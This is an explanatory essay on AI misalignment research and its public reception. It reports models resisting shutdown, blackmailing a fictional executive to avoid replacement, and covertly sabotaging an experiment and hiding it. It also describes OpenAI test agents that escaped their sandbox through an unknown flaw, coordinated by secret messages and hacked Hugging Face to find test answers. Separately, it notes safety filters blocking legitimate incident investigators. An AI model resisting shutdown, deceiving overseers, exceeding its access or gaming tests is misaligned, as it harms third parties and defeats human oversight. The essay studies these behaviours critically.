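In Palisade's test, which had no affair or villain, researchers gave a model a series of math problems to request one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems.

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports figures from the fullest version of the study, which covered thirteen models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding an instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt made clear that the order applied even if the problems remained unfinished. It fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other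 instruction."

Thorstad finds the high initial rates unsurprising. Palisade had told the models to finish a task and given them no reason to think a shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. On this reading, the models had two conflicting orders and followed the one that seemed to be the purpose of the exercise.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this explanation directly in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025). They ran a similar setup 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro for each version of the instructions. With no advance notice, the model complied at once only 7% of the time. The team counted any other action as a failure to comply, including an attempt to hand in its answers early, so the other 93% is not a sabotage rate. When the prompt warned the model that it might receive a shutdown message and must obey it, compliance rose to 84%. When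 the prompt stated clearly that shutdown took priority over the math, compliance reached 100%.

The team then told the model that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. If the model had a drive to survive, it should have resisted, but compliance stayed at 100%. The same instructions eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, over 500 runs each. All three models also complied every time when the shutdown came after they had finished the problems.

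Gemini's written reasoning suggested a further cause. In 89% of the runs where Gemini received the warning and still did not comply immediately, this reasoning included speculation that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. A member of the team compared Gemini's position to that of an escape room player who spots the key to the next door and hears a voice announce that taking it will end the game. Many players would assume that the voice was part of the puzzle.

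Unclear instructions therefore explain most, but perhaps not all, of the shutdown result. The DeepMind team did not test Grok 4, which kept resisting shutdown after Palisade told it fairly plainly to stop. The team also accepted that the models might have a mild preference for staying on, which this test was too noisy to detect.

### What reached the public

The first reports were mostly accurate. Fortune (2025) said at the outset that Opus 4 had turned to blackmail "in a fictional test". Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) had an alarming headline, but its text mentioned the fictional emails, and the word "ability" in the headline fairly described what the test had measured.

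Coverage of the June study was less careful with the numbers. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, explained the forced choice and quoted the researchers' main caveat, but also said that DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, at 79%. The rates for GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3.5, Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick were 15%, 10%, 9% and 0%. The mistake probably came from a chart near the top of Anthropic's post that showed only five models, all with high rates. The chart with all 16 came much further down. Readers of the article would have concluded that every leading model was a likely blackmailer because of this reporting error, not because of any film.

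Later accounts of the blackmail test tended to omit that its setting was fictional. Ten months after the system card, Axios' *7 danger moments that show AI's darker side* listed the test alongside real mishaps, including an agent that deleted a researcher's email and another that caused an outage at Amazon. The entry credited Anthropic's researchers with the finding but did not mention that they had invented the person under threat. A program-written entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, went further. *AI Models Defy Shutdown* describes blackmail threats "against engineers" and lists workers among those affected and psychological harm among the types of harm. However, the program classified the case as a hazard, meaning something that could lead to harm, rather than an incident in which harm had occurred.

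Experts sometimes left out the context too. In a July 2025 lecture at the Royal Institution in London, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, described a chatbot that had learned it would be replaced and copied itself to another server. He said that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down" and that this had already happened. He was describing tests by Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models. Quanta Magazine's essayist looked up the transcripts and found that a person had told the chatbot to care about its goal. In one of Apollo's tests, the instruction to pursue the goal included the words "Nothing else matters." Hinton was right that a model had taken such a step in a test, but he attributed a motive to it without mentioning the instruction that could account for its behavior, much as Harari had done with the TaskRabbit story.

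Writing about the tests often mentioned HAL and Skynet. In August 2025 MIT Technology Review published an article titled "Open the pod bay doors, Claude". A blog post, *Claude is HAL*, described the models' behavior as "reminiscent of HAL 9000". In July 2025 the legal scholar Peter Salib argued in Lawfare that the experiments had moved rogue AI out of science fiction. Edwards, in the Ars Technica article that objected to such headlines, compared the models to a self-propelled lawnmower that runs over someone's foot, since nobody would say the lawnmower had decided to hurt anyone.

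The plot resembles HAL's, since Alex also learns from private communications that someone plans to switch it off. But the resemblance comes from the scenario the researchers wrote, and noticing it doesn't mean believing anything false. People went beyond the evidence when they treated it as settled that the machine wanted to live, or when they took the victim for a real person because writers had shortened the story.

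Anthropic's researchers discussed self-preservation at length and published outputs in which models wrote that "Self-preservation is critical". Someone who had never heard of HAL could have picked up the idea that the models wanted to live from reading this. Films may well have made that idea easier to accept, but in this case people did not need films to come across it.

### Apes, actors and dessert

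The most thorough criticism of the research was *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by scientists at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It compared studies of AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and reportedly signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers who lived with their animals and badly wanted them to talk collected such anecdotes. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was a jumble of sixteen signs asking for an orange.

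Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on scheming. They argue that much of it relies on striking examples without measuring how often the behavior occurs, and that many studies lack a control condition that could rule out a more ordinary explanation. They give the example of a user who tells a model to recommend one dessert and then says another is better, after which the model wavers between the two. A model that wavers between finishing a task and shutting down is showing the same pattern, but nobody would call the dessert result a threat to humanity, so on their view much of the apparent threat comes from the story used in the test.

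Summerfield and colleagues also object to words that attribute beliefs and intentions to a model. Anthropic had written that models "intentionally choose harmful actions" and that they understood the ethics of their actions. Summerfield and colleagues compare the model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without becoming one. A model can take on many roles, and what it does in one may tell us little about what it will do in another. When a model appears to plot in its written reasoning, they accept this as suggestive but warn against reading the reasoning as a transcript of thought.

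The dessert example is the stronger of these points, and the DeepMind team's work supports it, since the resistance to shutdown disappeared once the instructions no longer conflicted. The example works less well against the blackmail study, which had controls and ran each model 100 times. A better objection to that study is that its scenario was contrived, since the researchers built it to draw out blackmail. One can explain GPT-4.1's behavior as obedience, because it blackmailed Kyle only when it had received a goal to defend. Opus 4 is harder to explain this way, because it blackmailed Kyle in 86% of runs with no assigned goal and an assurance that its successor would do the same job.

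Anthropic's researchers could not say why, but they suspected a mixture of causes, including poor reasoning and the model's doubts about the setup. In some runs the model distrusted the assurance. In others it reasoned that its removal must be bad for the company because it had been useful, moved directly to self-preservation, or invented a rule that permitted it.

### Why the researchers stage such tests

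Summerfield and colleagues wanted better experiments because they took the risk seriously. They conceded that models improve so fast that a study with every possible control might come out too late. They disagree with the people who run the tests mostly about what one can conclude from a staged failure.

Anthropic's answer is that the tests look for failures before they can do damage. They resemble crash tests, which show what happens to passengers when a car hits a wall, but not how often cars hit walls. Similarly, the 96% figure shows that the safety training of mid-2025 could fail badly in a situation its designers had not prepared for, but not how often such failures happen in ordinary use. Salib took the results seriously for a similar reason, but noted that the models turned to crime mainly when they had reason to think ethical strategies would fail.

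A second reply is that AI can cause harm without malice. Edwards made this point himself with the example of a lawnmower, which still injures people if its sensor is faulty. The DeepMind team called its finding evidence of "accident risk", meaning harm that neither the user nor the model intended and that results from ambiguous instructions. An agent that misreads an order to stop is dangerous even if it has no desire to keep running.

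Several commenters on the DeepMind post thought this conceded too much to the skeptics. One of them argued, much as Omohundro had in 2008, that a model needs no inborn drive to survive, since almost any goal gives it a reason to stay running. On that view, a clear instruction about shutdown addresses only that case, and the same reasoning could lead the model to take some other unwelcome step that nobody had thought to forbid, like the attack on the communication tower in Hamilton's story. A member of the DeepMind team replied that it matters greatly whether the goal comes from the instructions or from the model. If developers can reliably write "obeying us comes first" into a prompt, they have a dangerous tool that they can at least steer, whereas a model with its own lasting goals would be a dangerous agent.

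They were really disagreeing about whether such sentences will keep working as models take on longer tasks and get better at pursuing goals. The 2025 tests cannot settle that. These sentences worked well on some models, less well on Grok 4, and only partly in the blackmail scenario.

Thorstad doubts that the tests show much about catastrophe. The shutdown study put no one at risk of harm, so it can't show what a model would do if it were about to cause a disaster. A model may also care about several things, and if human welfare is one of them, the prospect of a catastrophe gives it a reason to accept shutdown. Thorstad adds that most of the persistent resistance came from one of the thirteen models, and that the other twelve could count as evidence against the worry. These are fair objections to a prediction of extinction, but they are less reassuring for a company about to give an agent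 access to its email.

### What newer models do

Some models have since improved greatly on the original test. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has resorted to blackmail on it. In *From 8B to Frontier*, an outside team repeated the work with 22 models from nine developers, under instructions that ranged from safety reminders to an assurance that no human would review the model's actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 misbehaved in 0% to 1% of runs under every condition. DeepSeek V3.2 still let the fictional executive die in every run.

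A perfect score means less if a company has trained its model on the test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain that the safety training for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and did not prepare the models to act as agents. In the blackmail scenario, the models fell back on patterns from their training text, including science fiction. Training on similar scenarios could bring the blackmail rate close to zero, but it improved behavior in unfamiliar situations much less. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received this training, misbehaved far more often in such situations than later models. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this approach makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

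The team got better results by training a model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and received thoughtful advice. These conversations reduced misbehavior in the tests as much as a 28-times-larger set of near-copies of the blackmail scenario. Because they were so different from that scenario, in which the AI faced the dilemma, this is better evidence that the improvement would carry over to other situations. The team also ran its experiments on models whose initial training predated the publication of the blackmail study, so the study could not have been in that training data. Newer models may have been trained on text about it, which could partly explain their good scores.

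Models still fail in newer scenarios. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put 12 models into a fictional AI laboratory about to run an experiment the model had already objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs, though many of them openly stopped or changed the work without permission. Lynch and colleagues describe these results as early warning signs, not real incidents. They advise against ranking models by the rates, because they had searched for failures by adjusting the scenario to particular models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation, more often than any other model.

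Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reported on tests by researchers in Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models acted to prevent the shutdown of other models. The computer scientist Dawn Song told the magazine that her team's prompts had not stressed completing any goal. This weakens the explanation that conflicting orders caused the behavior, at least for that test.

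### What happens outside the laboratory

In June 2025 Anthropic knew of no deployed model that had behaved as its models did in the blackmail scenario, and its researchers did not expect such cases to be common. One reason is that businesses almost never write prompts that stress the model's goal. Fortune's article about the Berkeley and Santa Cruz tests also described work by a Google DeepMind team, which found that sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing without such prompts. Someone who read the 96% headline and worried about their own email assistant was therefore worrying far more than the evidence supported.

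By the summer of 2026, Lynch and colleagues could point to a somewhat similar case outside a test. An AI agent had submitted code to matplotlib, a free graphics library, and a volunteer who helps maintain the library rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude had gone beyond its permissions, for example by submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The company judged their impact minimal and considered them much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed that July and September. Neither the attack on the volunteer nor any of the four kinds of action in Anthropic's report was an attempt to avoid shutdown.

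## Whether AI models learn the villain's part from fiction

Developers train chatbots on huge collections of human writing, including novels, film scripts and plot summaries about machines that turn on their makers. Fiction may therefore have shaped the models as well as the people who judge them. If so, the resemblance between HAL and the blackmailing models of 2025 is partly real, and science fiction helped to produce it.

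### How a model continues a scene

A language model estimates how likely each possible next word is in a stretch of text. It learns to do this in pretraining, when it makes such predictions across a vast body of text and an algorithm adjusts it to reduce its errors. To generate text, a program picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Suppose the text so far is "The computer learned that the crew planned to disconnect it, so it". People who write such sentences seldom have the computer go along with the plan, so a model that predicts well will rate that continuation as unlikely. The model doesn't need a wish to survive to write that the computer resists.

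Developers turn a language model into a chatbot by giving it a script, in which a hidden opening describes a helpful assistant and the user's messages then alternate with the model's continuations. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, proposed calling this role-play, because the program produces what a character of that description would plausibly say. The term lets people say that the character lies or wants something without attributing lies or wants to the program. The conversation keeps adding to the character's description, so users can steer a chatbot into another part without meaning to. A chat that resembles a love triangle can lead it to play a rejected lover, and a chat about switching the program off can lead it to play a machine that attacks people to protect itself. Shanahan and colleagues warned that "life will imitate art, quite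 literally", and named *2001* and the Terminator films as sources of the machine's part.

They also pointed out that, unlike an actor, who studies one character in advance, a model keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the text grows. They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object doesn't pick one. It gives answers that are consistent with each other, so it may name a different object if the player asks it to redo its final answer. This fits the blackmail tests, in which the same model, given the same emails, made the threat in some runs but not in others.

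Shanahan and colleagues were describing models that had only been pretrained. Commercial chatbots also go through post-training, in which developers use sample conversations and rewards to teach the model how to behave, and it was unclear in 2023 how well the role-play idea would apply to them. Later work suggests that much of what a model learns about characters in pretraining survives post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examined two open models for patterns of internal activity that correspond to four character traits. In one model, the patterns had formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and post-training changed how strongly the traits showed without erasing the patterns. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) raises the resulting concern that an assistant assembled from fragments of many people's writing may inherit values its developers never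 intended.

### Changing what a model reads

Researchers can test whether text about AI affects a model by changing how much of it they train the model on. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several small models from scratch, one of them on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out almost all discussion of AI, including hostile portrayals of characters such as HAL 9000. This filtering affected about 9% of the text. Other models were trained on the ordinary text plus a small share of invented documents, about 1% in the main versions. In these documents, an AI faced a temptation and either gave in or behaved well. They were written as research papers, news stories, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and movie plot summaries.

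The team then gave each model thousands of questions with two possible answers, one of which went against the people in charge. In one question, the model was designing its successor and could give it either the developers' goals or, secretly, its own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad answer. The middle column covers questions for which the team had written no matching documents, and the last column shows results on the main questions after post-training.

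| Training text | Main questions | Questions without matching documents | Main questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 41% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad-AI documents added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Bad-AI documents added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 48% |
| Good-AI documents added throughout | 9% | 6% | 12% |

Choosing at random would give the bad answer half the time, so the 45% is not in itself a sign of villainy. The differences between models matter more, because they show that text about AI can change how a model answers as an AI. Bad examples had the most influence when they came last. When they were spread throughout training, they had little effect at first, and after post-training the model that had seen them chose the bad answer less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest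 that early exposure to bad behavior makes that behavior easier for later training to target.

The experiment gives little reason to ask novelists to stop writing about killer machines, because adding good examples worked far better than removing existing text. It also can't show how much fiction contributed, since the filter removed journalism and technical papers along with stories. In a side experiment, teaching good behavior through fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, worked much worse than using the invented documents. Tice and colleagues suspect that plot and scenery diluted the lesson, and that the documents benefited from resembling the test questions.

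Choosing between two answers is also very different from sending a threatening email. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a more realistic test. The researchers trained versions of a model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on about 230,000 of the documents about either good or bad AIs. They then trained all the versions to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. On the original questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. When the models worked as agents, the researchers could not tell the versions apart. On a version of the blackmail test, the model trained on good AIs behaved better than the one trained on bad AIs, but both did at least as well as a model that had seen neither set. This is some evidence against the idea that reading about villainous AIs teaches blackmail. The researchers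 guess that any discussion of AI misconduct makes a model more alert to the issue.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how easily later training can override this kind of reading. Their models chose which ship to send on a trading run. The researchers first trained one model on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of documents about dispatchers who followed a fair-minded charter, then taught it the job with 8,192 examples in which the charter and the highest profit pointed to the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. That fell to 13% when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that put profit first. In conversation, however, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

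If the same holds for villains, later training should easily override a villain's role that a model learned from fiction, at least in the situations that training covers. The role is most likely to appear in situations that later training missed.

### Where Claude's blackmail came from

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic had judged a gap of this kind "largely responsible" for the blackmail by the company's own models. They thought that Claude had treated the test prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. They also considered whether the safety training had accidentally rewarded such behavior or other training had caused it as a side effect.

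The most telling evidence came from a related test in which Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This makes sense if safety training tied good conduct to a character called Claude. But the model still misbehaved fairly often under its own name.

The team also trained models on invented stories in which an AI behaved well, none specifically about blackmail. The most successful version combined the stories with documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories described the character's thoughts as it made a decision, which let the researchers teach reasons as well as actions. Including reasons also helped when they trained a model directly on scenarios like the tests.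 Examples in which the AI merely declined to misbehave cut the average rate of misbehavior from 22% to 15%, while examples in which it also discussed its values cut the rate to about 3%.

Anthropic's public claim was narrower. In a statement on X quoted by Euronews (2026), it said the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiments support the broader claim, that the behavior came from pretraining, much more strongly. Good stories may reduce blackmail whatever caused it. A direct test would train an otherwise identical model without the stories about evil AIs and put it through the blackmail scenario. Tice and colleagues came closest to this test, but their models were too small to work as agents.

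Anthropic might be expected to like an explanation that traces its product's misbehavior to other people's writing. Kutasov and colleagues did not let the company off, though, since they blamed a gap in its own safety training. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also worried in print about the many science fiction stories of AI rebellion in training data. A blogger who collected such remarks in *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* thinks he may see this as the most important threat of misbehaving AI. ("Hyperstition" is a name for ideas that come true because people spread them.)

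Skeptics had already questioned the idea. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, discussed an experiment in which training on documents about cheating made a model more inclined to cheat. The group objected that such concentrated training affects a model far more than the same documents would if they were scattered through its pretraining, and that even simple post-training greatly reduced the cheating. The group publishes stories about AI takeover, so it has a stake in the answer, but the objection is sound and also applies to most of the later experiments, including Anthropic's.

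AI models can also learn harmful behavior from stories about human villains. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice, none of which contained an AI. In 100 of the stories, the adviser was insulted and began slipping harmful suggestions into friendly answers. The trained model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user turned rude, and in none in which the user stayed polite. A model could therefore have learned to blackmail from thrillers or court reports about people. The researchers also found that models copied characters who resembled a helpful assistant more than they copied dismissive ones. That might make the courteous HAL a stronger influence than Skynet, though they did not test either.

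### Goals and thrillers as rival explanations

*When AI Says It Feels* (2026) summarizes a rival view that models resist shutdown because being shut down would stop them from finishing a task. This explanation doesn't depend on models learning from fiction, and it fits GPT-4.1, which blackmailed Kyle only when it had a goal to defend. Shanahan and colleagues also cite a 2022 finding that some forms of post-training made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation.

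Kutasov and colleagues did not fully exclude this possibility. Part of their evidence against the other two sources was that further reinforcement learning did not make the models behave worse, but they used training tasks designed to make models harmless. An agent would be more likely to learn to push past obstacles from training that rewards finishing long coding jobs, and the experiment provides little evidence about that kind of training.

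The two explanations can also work together. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic study of models that learned to cheat on their training tasks and then began to misbehave in other ways. Conventional safety training made them behave well in chats but not when they acted as agents. The wider misbehavior disappeared when researchers used documents to break the association between this kind of cheating and being bad. The models learned to cheat because cheating earned rewards, but the spread to other misconduct depended on the link between cheating and being bad in the text they had learned from.

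The scenario itself may also be a cause. If Anthropic's worry about a "Chekhov's gun" effect is right, the blackmail tests may show only that models can complete a thriller plot. This is part of the role-play explanation, since the model takes its cue from the scenario and the ending from its training text. It implies that a model would behave better when its situation doesn't resemble a story. The shutdown tests, which used math problems, give this some support, because clearer instructions removed most of the resistance.

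But ordinary working documents can also give a model a part to play. In the 2026 test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with an experiment, Lynch and colleagues had filled its workspace with messages in which "Gemini" had already objected twice and lost the argument. The model read this history and continued in the role of the colleague who had written it. It reasoned that canceling the job would alert the team, and replaced a data file with zeros so that the run would only appear to work. This part is closer to a stubborn dissenter in an office than to HAL. The researchers had invented the messages, but real agents also work from logs and old emails, which may contain similar arguments.

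The evidence suggests that Claude's blackmail came mainly from pretraining, but how much science fiction contributed is unknown. Goal pursuit remains a serious explanation for some models, and will probably matter more as developers train agents on longer tasks.

### What an observer gets right and wrong

Based on Anthropic's statement, The Next Web (2026) concluded that Claude "did what the stories said it would do". If that is correct, a person who compared the model with HAL had noticed a real resemblance, and telling them they had seen too many films would miss the point.

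Observers might still be wrong about why the model made its threat. HAL appears to fear being switched off. A model that continues a scene as HAL would may have no such fear, and the threat alone isn't enough to tell whether it does. The model's own explanation is also weak evidence. If it writes that self-preservation is critical, it may be drawing on the same stories that led the observer to expect those words, so the explanation may not be independent evidence. Fiction could cause overcredulity in this way even when the observer describes the behavior accurately, because the model's words seem to confirm the film's account of a machine's motives.

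### Why role-play can do real harm

An AI agent can do harm while role-playing, though the term can make its threats sound harmless. Acting is safe because the gun is a prop and everyone on the set knows it, but an AI agent may have a working email account that sends messages to real people. Shanahan and colleagues made this point in 2023, when few chatbots could do more than write text. They observed that someone tricked into sending real money to a real bank account would take little comfort from learning that the program was only playing a part. They thought an agent playing a character with a survival instinct could do at least as much harm as a person under serious threat.

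In 2026, an AI agent attacked a volunteer for rejecting its code. The agent may have been writing the kind of post that aggrieved programmers write, without any grievance of its own, but it still attacked him in public.

The explanation does matter for prevention. If an agent resists because shutdown would stop it from reaching a goal, its developers need to change how it weighs that goal against human instructions. If it is playing a role, they need to keep it in the character they trained, even when its name, its tools or the tone of its emails point to a different one. Anthropic's experiment with names suggests that in 2025 a small change could be enough to make a model less likely to stay in that character.

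## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

The blackmail and shutdown tests used fictional victims, but in July 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and nobody there had told the agents to attack anyone outside the test. Newspapers reported that the agents had gone "rogue", and the Associated Press compared the event to *The Terminator*.

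The break-in happened, unlike the drone test that Colonel Hamilton described, and both companies published accounts of it. People who found it alarming were reacting to a real event, but they may also have believed things that came from films and that the accounts didn't support.

### What the companies disclosed

Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on July 16. Over the previous weekend, an intruder had entered part of the company's internal systems and reached some datasets and several credentials, which let people and programs log in. The company wrote that the attack was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". It had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data, and had reported the attack to law enforcement.

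Hugging Face's monitoring software had caught the intrusion by using a language model to pick out suspicious patterns among routine alerts. The security team then used AI agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 events and find out what the intruder had done. The team first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, but still could not determine whose AI had attacked them.

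On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the AI was its own. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and others on a more capable prototype. OpenAI had been testing them on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. Willison (2026) explained in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that academic researchers had built ExploitGym's 898 problems from real security flaws in popular software. The agent has to turn a known flaw into a working attack and prove that it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data, called a flag, from the system it attacked.

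OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and left off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its products. It relied on the test environment to contain them. The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could install software through an internal service. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might store solutions to the test, and broke in to look for them. OpenAI wrote that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and had gone "to extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal".

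OpenAI said in a technical report on August 26 that between July 11 and 13 the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of code.

The report also gave more detail on how OpenAI found out. In July, the company had written only that its security team discovered the activity internally. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led its staff to agents that had broken into OpenAI's own network. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI therefore learned of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

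### How "rogue" got into the headlines

The day before OpenAI said its model was responsible, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) covered the attack as security news, describing what the intruder had stolen and how AI had helped the investigators. The tone changed after OpenAI's announcement. Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) and the headline of Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* both attributed the word "rogue" to the company. The security writer Cluley (2026), in *OpenAI's AI "goes rogue" and hacks Hugging Face*, collected other headlines, including "Humanity is no longer in control of its most awesome creation."

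OpenAI's statement does not contain the word "rogue". Fatimah quoted a remark by its chief executive, Sam Altman, about "a significant security incident". Journalists added the word "rogue" themselves and then reported it as an admission.

The change of tone had a better cause than films, however. Until July 21, Hugging Face had assumed that an attacker was using the agents, perhaps with a commercial model whose safeguards the attacker had defeated. The news that no human had ordered the attack would have been big even if there had never been films about AI. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, called the attack the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organization's systems from start to finish on their own.

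Several experts quickly objected to the word "rogue". Stokel-Walker (2026) wrote in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that it suggests an agent that rebelled or became malicious. He quoted Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, who said, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Woodward thought the agent had basically cheated. In *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, Bode quoted Oli Buckley, a professor at Loughborough University, who said that the models had not decided to attack Hugging Face "while twirling their digital moustache" but had pursued their objective further than their operators expected.

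Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that "rogue" was accurate if it meant behavior far outside what OpenAI intended, and misleading if it meant that the model had developed malicious goals. The first meaning is common outside fiction. Banks call an employee who secretly exceeds trading limits a rogue trader, even if the employee only wants to improve the results the bank judges them on. In that sense, the word fits an agent that breaks the rules of a test to get a better score fairly well.

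Readers who took "rogue" in Hobbhahn's first sense therefore believed nothing false, but those who took it to mean that the AI had turned on humanity believed more than the evidence supported, even on the first day, because OpenAI gave a more mundane motive in its statement. Nobody measured how many readers understood the word each way. Editors kept using it. Stokel-Walker's article opens with Woodward's objection, but its web title is "What OpenAI's rogue agent really did in the Hugging Face hack".

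### Skynet Day

*James Cameron tried to warn us*, by Associated Press reporters Kellman and Bahr (2026), made the fullest comparison with films. Kellman and Bahr wrote that "Skynet Day" had become shorthand for July 22 but quoted no one who used the phrase. They also mentioned HAL reading the astronauts' lips, the alien queen in *Aliens* learning to use an elevator, the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park* opening a door, and the "Frankensteinian" question of what happens when a creation breaks out.

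The *Jurassic Park* comparison fits best, although it involves no machine. The velociraptors open the door because they are hunting, not because they hate the people who built the park, and their owners have overestimated the locks. Comparing the agents to HAL or Skynet adds motives that neither company's account contained. Kellman and Bahr wrote that such films show technology advancing until it becomes "self-aware, strategic and highly problematic for humanity". The agents were strategic and caused problems, but nobody had reported any sign of self-awareness, so that idea probably came from the films.

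However, Kellman and Bahr did not claim that the agents were self-aware. Halfway through the article, they wrote that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand", then discussed actual military uses of AI, such as the Israeli systems that suggest targets. They also doubted that Cameron had meant to warn anyone, since the idea for *The Terminator* reportedly came from a fever dream. An attentive reader would have learned roughly what happened, but someone who saw only the headline might not have.

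The label did lead to one small factual error, in another program-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor. OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) gives July 22 as the date on which the system escaped and attacked. The break-in had ended on July 13, and July 22 was the day after OpenAI's announcement. In the second Terminator film, Skynet attacks on a specific date, Judgment Day, and the program seems to have taken "Skynet Day" literally as the date of the real attack.

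Other people mentioned science fiction without getting anything wrong. Willison called the event "science fiction that happened" in his title, but he reconstructed it from the ExploitGym paper and the two companies' statements, and described agents that broke out to cheat on a test. One reader commented under Hugging Face's disclosure that the attack was "literally the plot of terminator 2". The same reader congratulated the security team and found its use of GLM-5.2 promising, so they had evidently understood the report.

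### What the agents were trying to do

In July, nobody outside OpenAI could check what the agents had been trying to achieve. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at the company reading the agents' messages and written reasoning. Their findings appeared on August 26 in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

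The attack was much larger than OpenAI's first statement suggested. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the prototype, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

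Many of these agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its flaws cannot be turned into a working attack. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 198 of the 898 problems had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed with each other.

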